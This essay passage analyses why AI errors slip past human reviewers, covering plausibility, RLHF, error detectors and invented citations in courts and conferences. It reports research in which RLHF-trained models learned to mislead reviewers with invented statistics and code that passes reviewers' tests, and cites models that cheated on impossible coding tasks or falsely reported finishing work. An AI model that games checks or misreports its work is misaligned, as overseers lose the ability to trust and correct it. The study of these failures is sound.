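Trust in machines doesn't fully explain these results. If it did, people would accept absurd answers as readily as believable ones and copy the AI's judgement unchanged. The AI gave the Lille physicians a list with the invented disease first, but most of those who listed it moved it down to second or third place. The participants who checked code had the same agent throughout and still caught very different shares of the defects. So people do respond to content, at least when they know something about the subject. In the film experiments,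 they mostly didn't, and trust in the AI (or in any adviser with an answer) may explain more of those results.

Fluent wording probably makes people miss more errors of all kinds, as the study by Oliveira and colleagues suggests, but it can't explain why people catch some fluent errors and miss others. The film experiments can't measure the effect of fluency, because the group without AI received no advice.

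A chatbot's manner can affect how susceptible people are to its errors, even when it carries no information about the facts. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin varied a chatbot's etiquette while participants took a difficult quiz. Politeness made participants less susceptible to the chatbot's hallucinations, though one might have expected it to lower their guard.

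None of these experiments varied how sure the AI sounded, so they can't show how much the AI's stated confidence contributes. In the programming study, participants were nearly as confident when they had not fixed the silent defect as when they had. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed it and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, after they had seen their results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. An organisation that sent only the cases its reviewers felt unsure about to a second reviewer would therefore miss most of the undetected errors.

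Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) come closest to varying the error itself. Their experiment with 419 people varied the degree of hallucination (none, minor or major) and whether a warning about possible inaccuracies appeared. But a major hallucination isn't necessarily implausible. An invented biography of an unknown scientist might be entirely believable, while a tiny change, such as moving a birthday to 31 February, can be absurd. Larger departures from the truth also give a reader more chances to notice something wrong. To isolate plausibility, an experiment has to replace one answer with another of the same type and size.

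### An experiment that would test the claim

The Moses experiments did something like this with trick questions. A version for AI errors would start with questions about topics such as inventors, capital cities or drug doses. Each question would have one right answer and a known list of wrong ones, and most participants wouldn't be able to answer it from memory. The researchers would ask a model each question many times and record how often it gave each wrong answer. These frequencies give q(y) in the earlier formula for catch rates.

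Participants would then see one answer at a time in a fixed sentence, such as "The inventor was Thomas Edison", and accept or reject it. Half of the answers would be right. The wrong ones would be drawn either from the model's distribution or uniformly from the list. All answers would have the same wording, length and tone, and none would include an explanation.

Each participant sees both kinds of error mixed in with the same correct answers, so one false-alarm rate applies to both. A difference in catch rates therefore can't come from participants being more suspicious in one condition.

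With enough judgements, the researchers could also estimate a(y), the chance that people accept a given wrong answer y. If the argument fails, they could use these estimates to find out where. Suppose a question has four wrong answers, which the model gives in 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its errors. If people accept them 30%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time, they accept 31% of the model's errors and 30% of wrong answers picked at random. The gap is only one percentage point, even though people respond to plausibility and the model strongly favours one answer, because that answer isn't the one people find most believable.

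If people caught 75% of random errors and 60% of the model's errors, about 150 independent judgements of each kind of error would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. A real experiment would need more, because judgements by the same person, or about the same question, tend to be correlated.

The same design can separate the rival explanations. Researchers could attribute half of the answers to an AI and half to a person, and add a phrase such as "I'm certain" to some of each. If trust in machines matters, participants should catch fewer errors of both kinds in the answers attributed to the AI. If plausibility matters, a gap between the two kinds of error should remain whichever source participants see. Testing specialists as well as laypeople would show whether the gap shrinks with knowledge of the subject, as the Lille and programming results suggest.

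Mixing the model's errors with random ones could make the gap look smaller than it is in practice, because a few absurd answers may put people on their guard and help them catch the believable ones that follow. A second version should therefore give one group only the model's errors and another group only random ones, with the same number of right answers in each. People in the second group would soon learn that the source makes silly mistakes, which might raise their false-alarm rate, so the researchers would have to compare d′ as well as the catch rates.

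## How training on human approval selects errors that people miss

A model's errors can look right even if its prior doesn't favour believable answers. Developers train models on what people approve of, and they often run checks that remove obvious mistakes before an overseer sees the output. Both tend to leave the errors that those people or checks missed.

### The prior, the filter and the reward

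In the invented cotton gin example, the prior alone led a teacher without the key to accept 38% of the model's errors. Now add a first teacher with the same habits, who throws out every answer that looks wrong. Of 100 errors, 35 of the 70 Edisons and 3 of the 30 obscure names get past. A second teacher who judges these afresh by the same standards accepts about 18 of the 38, or 47%. The catch rate has fallen from 62% to 53%, although the model hasn't changed. If a is an error's chance of being accepted, a filter like this raises the acceptance rate at the next stage by

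Var(a) / mean(a)

where both run over the model's errors. The same thing happens with random errors. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the four names, the first teacher would catch 80% of them and the second only 65% of the rest. Even so, the filter makes the overseer safer, because 18 errors in 100 get through instead of 38.

Rewarding a model for approval changes what it writes. If the model earns a point each time the teacher accepts its answer, it may learn to write "Edison" every time and to add an invented patent number, which raises the acceptance rate for "Edison" from 50% to 70%. The teacher still sees all 100 errors but now accepts 70 of them.

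Researchers can tell these causes apart by comparing a model's output at different stages. If the prior is responsible, believable errors should dominate when a base model answers with no filter. If a filter is responsible, they should dominate in what the overseer receives but not in the model's first drafts. If the reward is responsible, people should miss more of the errors in unfiltered drafts after training than before it, and training on true correctness shouldn't have the same effect. The errors should also be ones that the particular reviewers tend to miss. For example, a model trained on the approval of reviewers who test code with small numbers might write code that fails on large ones.

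The causes can overlap. When a coding agent rewrites its program until the tests pass, the tests are a filter that acts much like a reward. A reward can only reinforce outputs that the model sometimes produces, and these depend on its prior.

### Approval that rose without correctness

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects real reviewers.

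The experiment used two small models with 7 billion parameters each. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments. Another, more general reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

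For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available to them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

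| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. For reading with the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a change of −1.8 points.

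These figures also imply that almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. A wrong output that is accepted adds to both the approval rate and the rate of wrong judgements, so if correctness stays the same, the share of such outputs rises by half the sum of the two increases. In programming that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, which accounts for all the extra approval. In reading, almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers with the general reward, and with the task-specific reward reviewers accepted fewer right answers than before. Greater trust would have raised approval of right and wrong outputs alike, so the reviewers must have become worse at telling them apart.

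Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues report that the reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and a reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also argued more consistently after training, when previously it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and its errors of logic became subtler.

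Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test that a reviewer wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program, which the reviewer had caught, passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

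The reading result is about arguments more than answers. Wen and colleagues measured accepted errors only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one, and the rise in accepted errors from 41.0% to 65.1% came entirely from the supporting argument. The experiment therefore doesn't compare prior-following errors with random ones. But the arguments also contain factual claims, and the invented ones became more believable.

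In a smaller follow-up with 160 questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the approval-like reward, rather than further training in general, caused the larger rise. The evidence is stronger for programming than for reading, because the reward for the right answer did not depend on the quality of the reading model's arguments.

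### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for the reading experiments and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model answering the questions therefore usually couldn't know the answer, and the reward model, which never saw the story, could judge only how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the models learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

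They then reran the version with the general reward on a newer model, Llama 3.1. Both models received the full story, and the first one reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. That did not happen here, so the shortened stories can't fully explain the fall.

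Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become harder to catch. If acceptance of wrong answers had risen as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%, undetected errors would still have fallen from about 24 to about 20 per 100 answers, because far fewer answers were wrong.

The criticism is less damaging to the programming result. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, and the cap on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect.

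That version also includes a reply from the original team, who say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The reply doesn't show that the experiment represents standard practice, since a developer would normally try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. *The Policy Cliff* therefore overstates the study's realism in calling it a "real-world demonstration". But the flawed set-up resembles the conditions for confabulation, because the model lacks the fact, the judge who supplies the reward can't check it, and the reward depends on how convincing the answer sounds. Under those conditions, training made errors more convincing to people. When the model had the story, giving the right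 answer seems to have been the easier way to earn a reward.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They dispute how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

Reward models also predict human approval imperfectly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which developers use as reward models, and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to expose their biases. Some training therefore pushes a model towards features, such as length, that the reward model scores more highly than people would. An error that scores well because of such a bias may look suspicious to a human overseer.

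### Why approval might concentrate errors in blind spots

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that such agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive.

Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about a model's behaviour after release. If developers train agents on human feedback for such tasks, the agents learn to produce work that looks correct to the people judging it. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors will be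 concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They add that continued training could make errors harder to spot over time.

In most sciences, later experiments or practical failures expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for alignment, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

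The conclusion is about the mix of errors, which can change without any increase in hidden errors. Suppose an agent makes 30 visible errors and 10 hidden ones, and training removes 27 of the visible ones. The hidden share rises from 25% to 77%, but the number of hidden errors is still 10. That number rises only if training rewards hidden errors more than right answers. This can happen where the agent can't find the right answer, or where reviewers prefer a wrong one. The first case mostly applied to Wen's reading model. Both may apply to the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, so their argument is reasonable for those tasks, but they offer no experiment that measures it.

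Recent models still make many errors that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. They consider many such errors relatively easy to catch now, but expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

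Bowkis and colleagues also argue that agents will make "alien mistakes", errors that don't resemble human ones. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal) and names the file scheming_test.py. The model may see the name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, and a reviewer who checks the statistics and the test questions may never look at it.

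Training on human approval should remove strange errors where reviewers look and leave them where nobody checks. A reviewer can fail to object either because an error looks right or because it is somewhere they never look. So the argument that training favors errors people overlook is compatible with AI making alien mistakes, if the ones that survive are mostly in places nobody checks.

The third premise of the main argument, that what looks plausible to people overlaps with what the model's prior favours, then matters less. People can miss the problem without finding "scheming_test.py" a likely file name. By the formula for catch rates, all that matters is whether the errors a model makes most often are also the ones people tend to accept. That overlap can produce the match, but so can training on approval, even if the model's original prior was nothing like a person's.

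The argument that AI errors are especially hard to notice is weaker for a model that was not trained on human approval and that errs where people would never expect it to. Such a model has no particular tendency to choose answers that people find believable. Its errors might be conspicuous, or they might be as hard to notice as random errors of the same type.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

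Current models still make some visible errors despite all their training. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on every one of four attempts, the average fell to 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

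Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. The exam had more questions with pictures (316) than text-only questions (228), but even allowing for that, the models gave at least about twice as many wrong answers per question with pictures as per text-only question.

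Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, or what share of their errors are visual. But it does show that such failures still happen, which counts against a strong version of the approval argument, in which only hidden errors remain. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions built to be easy for people.

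An error on an easy question can be hard to see from the answer alone. If a picture shows four mugs and the model answers "five", anyone who looks at the picture can catch the mistake, but someone who reads only the answer can't. An overseer who uses a model to avoid looking at 500 pictures lacks the advantage that people had in the photograph experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

Models from different developers can also share errors that people rarely make. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason, such as missing a decisive visual cue.

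*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) gives an example in which models had to say which side of a painting a traveller entered from. The path leads back to the bottom edge, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all chose "the lower-left side", and each repeated that mistake every time it was asked, three times in all. Elorian helped build the test and chose this example for display, so it may not be typical.

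These errors differ from human ones only in that people looking at the picture don't make them. The overlap in the third premise concerns people who haven't checked, and they would find "the lower-left side" believable. Similarly, almost everyone who hadn't seen the picture of the five-legged dog in the experiments by Vo and colleagues would say it had four legs, though hardly anyone who counted them would.

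## Errors that look right but can be predicted or looked up

So far we have assumed that the overseer reads one answer at a time and has no idea where the mistakes will be. But people can learn to expect errors that follow a pattern, which they can't do with random errors. This is the main objection to the conclusion that prior-following errors are harder to catch, and for some questions it is decisive.

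Suppose a test has 100 "who invented" questions, ten of which have Edison as the answer. A pupil knows half of the answers, including five of the ten Edisons, and writes "Edison" for everything else. The finished paper has 55 Edisons, 45 of them wrong, and 45 other names, all right. A teacher who knows the pupil's habit can find every error by looking up only the 55 Edisons. If the pupil had guessed a different inventor each time, the teacher would have had to look up nearly every answer.

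The same approach fails for capital cities. A teacher can learn that a pupil writes down the largest city whenever they are unsure, and so can predict what the wrong answers will look like. But in most countries the largest city is the capital, so most of the right answers fit the habit too, and the teacher can't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

### Looking wrong, being predictable and being cheap to check

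It is easy to confuse whether an error looks wrong, whether someone could have predicted where it would be, and whether it is cheap to check. An error can have any one of these properties without the other two:

- A model's history of a village says that the local shop sold 40,000 pianos in 1911. That looks wrong, but nobody could have known that the mistake would be there, and finding the true figure means finding the shop's ledgers.
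- A model that reads scans calls every small lump of a common type harmless, because nearly all of them are. Doctors who know this can predict where it will miss a cancer, but each report looks right and checking one takes a biopsy.
- In a list of 200 restaurants, one telephone number has two digits swapped. It looks fine and could be anywhere in the list, but anyone can dial it.

Plausible errors are harder to catch by reading, but an overseer can catch more of them by predicting where they will occur and quickly looking up those answers. In the earlier invented example, reading alone caught 15% of prior-following errors and 90% of random ones. Suppose the overseer can also look up a tenth of the answers, and that a lookup always reveals an error. If the overseer picks those answers at random, the catch rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 24%, for prior-following errors and 91% for random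 ones. If the overseer predicts well enough that the tenth looked up contains 80% of the prior-following errors, the catch rate for those errors rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 83%. The tenth would have to contain about 89% of the prior-following errors for their catch rate to match the 91% for random ones.

Prediction can therefore make up most of the difference, but it has to be very good to make up all of it.

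### Whether people learn where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. Participants watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin said whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or override it for no gain or loss. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by using the feedback they got after every choice to learn when Marvin erred.

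People learned simple patterns. One participant, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, first distrusted small red circles, then small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Participants earned less when the pattern had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally less when the objects had more features.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong only on objects that fitted the pattern, the share of participants making the best choice rose towards 100%, even if Marvin got some of those objects right. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share stayed near 50%.

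The payments may partly explain that last result. On an object outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's verdict earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred there. Someone who overrode everything gave up very little, so sensible caution could look like a failure to learn. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the worst-performing quarter of participants to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

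Language models' errors are harder to learn, because they seldom have such a clean boundary. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked for types of question on which a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. Among school mathematics problems sorted by skill, they found five such types for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Someone who had learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still miss 89% of its errors. A lower cut-off would have covered more errors but produced more false alarms. Even with the cut-off they used, avoiding the model on a flagged type can mean giving up two right answers for each error avoided.

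Stringham and colleagues then taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 became better at predicting when it would fail. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues had found no benefit from such teaching, but it measured whether people answered more questions correctly with the model's help. Someone can know that a model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer. For an overseer who can look things up, predicting the failure is the more relevant skill.

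The gains did not extend to every subject, however. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied the descriptions to the wrong questions. Participants also saw the same questions before and after the teaching, and the study had no untaught comparison group.

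Without teaching, people generalise from the answers they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing a model's answer to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve the harder problems is unlikely to think of checking the easier ones.

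Surprising failures, such as errors on easy tasks, don't seem to reduce people's reliance on AI much more than expected ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. The experiment measured overall reliance on the tool, and Anthis and colleagues leave how easily people learn an error pattern to future work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

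### Errors that nobody notices teach nothing

Bansal's participants found out after each round how they had done, but people who use a language model often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the researchers told the model to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth question in the third experiment, the model argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence.

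When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% of them to change their last answer if its previous four answers had been right, and 21% if all four had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference was not significant, so the model's earlier errors had no detectable effect on how far these students trusted its fifth answer.

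The students may have had some suspicion. In a separate experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), but on the last question they gave in to both about equally often. The students only had to learn that an assistant was unreliable, which should be easier than learning which kinds of question it gets wrong.

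Even with feedback, people are slow to learn how accurate an AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. They also carried expectations from one task to the next, so that a final estimate 10 points higher on one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Someone whose assistant is excellent at grammar may therefore start out trusting its travel plans too much.

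Plausible errors make this problem worse, because people learn only from the errors they notice. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 answers were wrong. An overseer who caught only 3 of them would think the model was wrong 3% of the time. The objection is therefore strongest for overseers who have some way to learn which answers were wrong besides their own suspicions.

### Invented references

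References that a model makes up are a good test of the objection because they look right, but people know to expect them and can usually check in about a minute whether one exists. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Since then courts have issued orders about AI, and lawyers have received ethics opinions and training courses. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists anyway.

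The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves, but a senior crown prosecutor in England also cited a case that didn't exist, reportedly after an internet search returned an AI answer, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

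People can catch these errors and still let them through. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

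Researchers make the same mistake. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

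The numbers are smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. One had a real title and the correct venue but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. An expert would have found it more convincing than a reference with unknown names.

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents. It withdrew the report in June 2026 after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero checked the report's 45 references and found that 5 pointed to real sources, 28 combined real names or articles with altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to identify (InternetUA, 2026, *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження*). At a minute each, someone could have tried to look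 up all 45 in under an hour.

### What the counts leave out

These cases show that several people can handle a piece of work without anyone checking its references, but not how often people catch an invented reference when they look for one. Calculating that rate would require both the number caught and the number missed, and none of these counts includes both.

Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations. It leaves out those that courts missed and those that a lawyer or clerk removed before filing. The NeurIPS scan, by contrast, found 100 fake references that reviewers missed, but nobody knows how many the reviewers caught. Their catch rate was at most 90% if they caught 900, and at most 20% if they caught 25. The rise in court cases could reflect more use of AI, more vigilant judges or more careless lawyers.

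The cases also don't show that people missed the errors because they were plausible. The 12 KPMG references that GPTZero couldn't identify got through along with the 28 more convincing ones, which suggests that nobody tried to look them up. People may leave references unchecked because the names are familiar, but also because they have a deadline.

Checks that are quick one at a time can also take a long time in total. If each of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers had 50 references, a number assumed for illustration, checking them all at a minute each would take about 4,000 hours and turn up one invented reference every 40 hours. Authors can check each reference much faster as they add it, since they should have the source open anyway. Software can do some of the searching, and Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with court records.

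### Where to direct checks

This suggests that overseers should choose what to check by the kind of claim and how much harm an error would do, since an answer that looks fine may still be wrong. Answers that look odd are still worth checking. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that incomplete or unnatural wording is often the easiest sign of a translation error for users to detect.

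Rare facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, are worth checking early because models often get them wrong. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, an hour of checking birthdays would find about 20 times as many errors as an hour of checking questions with a familiar default answer.

When a question has a familiar answer, the overseer has to look for signs that the case is an exception. Those signs are usually in the question or the evidence, as with the picture of the five-legged dog, and seldom in the model's answer. A doctor, for example, might check the model's standard advice most carefully for patients with an unusual history. Software package names that a model invents repeatedly are easier to catch, because a developer can keep a list of them.

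Claims with a source are worth checking because the check is easy, but finding the title isn't enough. The education reference with the wrong authors would pass a title search, and a real court decision may not contain the words a brief attributes to it. The overseer should confirm the authors and read the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Output from specialised tools needs the same checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

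The evidence for this advice is indirect. The experiments on ciphers and altered pictures support looking for exceptions, and the theory of singletons supports checking rare facts. But no experiment appears to have compared reviewers who used such a list with reviewers who had the same amount of time and checked whatever looked odd. The closest is the teaching study by Stringham and colleagues, in which participants got worse on some subjects when they misapplied what they had learned. Reviewers could misuse this list in the same way, for example by checking everything that isn't on it less carefully.

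The list can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues report from related work that people can perform worse with a more accurate model if it makes errors in new places, because they keep trusting it where the old model was reliable. This gives overseers another reason to check a random sample of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, although each random check is usually less likely to find an error than a targeted one.

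## Whether repeated sampling, model confidence or a second model reveals the error

An overseer who can check only some of a model's answers could use software to choose which ones. The software might flag answers that vary when the model is asked the same question several times, answers the model gives with low confidence, or answers that a second model disputes. These checks cost little to run and need no expert. But they rely on the probabilities that models assign to answers, so an error that follows the prior may escape them as easily as it escapes a human reader.

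### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect scattered errors. It measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning, in three steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten runs at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model decides.
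3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. The main version of the method adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group, but simply counting the answers works about as well.

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and highest if no two answers share a meaning. The table applies the counting version to four familiar questions, using invented counts.

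| Question | Ten answers, grouped | Entropy | Is the usual answer right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Kalai's birthday | Ten different dates | 2.30 | No |
| Target of sotorasib | 7 KRAS G12C, 3 KRAS G12D | 0.61 | Yes |
| Inventor of the cotton gin | 9 Edison, 1 Whitney | 0.33 | No |
| Capital of Australia | 10 Sydney | 0 | No |

Software that flags the highest scores first will catch the birthday, then flag the right answer about sotorasib before the Edison and Sydney answers.

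The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not whether their answers are true. If Edison really had invented the cotton gin, the same ten answers would still score 0.33. So when a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, semantic entropy can't show whether that answer is right.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

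Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. To flag 80% of the wrong answers, the method would also have to flag about 38% of the right ones.

The average of 0.790 covers all errors, including repeated ones. Farquhar and colleagues infer that scattered errors made up a large share of the models' mistakes. Those models date from 2023, so the share may be different now.

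### Errors that repeat on every run

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on errors that models repeat. They took a model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question and, if it was wrong, asked the question another 15 times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as repeated if all 15 answers meant the same as the first. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions.

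| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

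Semantic entropy did much worse on these errors partly because of how Tan and colleagues selected them. They chose errors on which the samples agreed, so the entropy is close to zero, and correct answers can only match that or vary more. This also explains the scores below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare repeated answers, but they also did worse on repeated errors.

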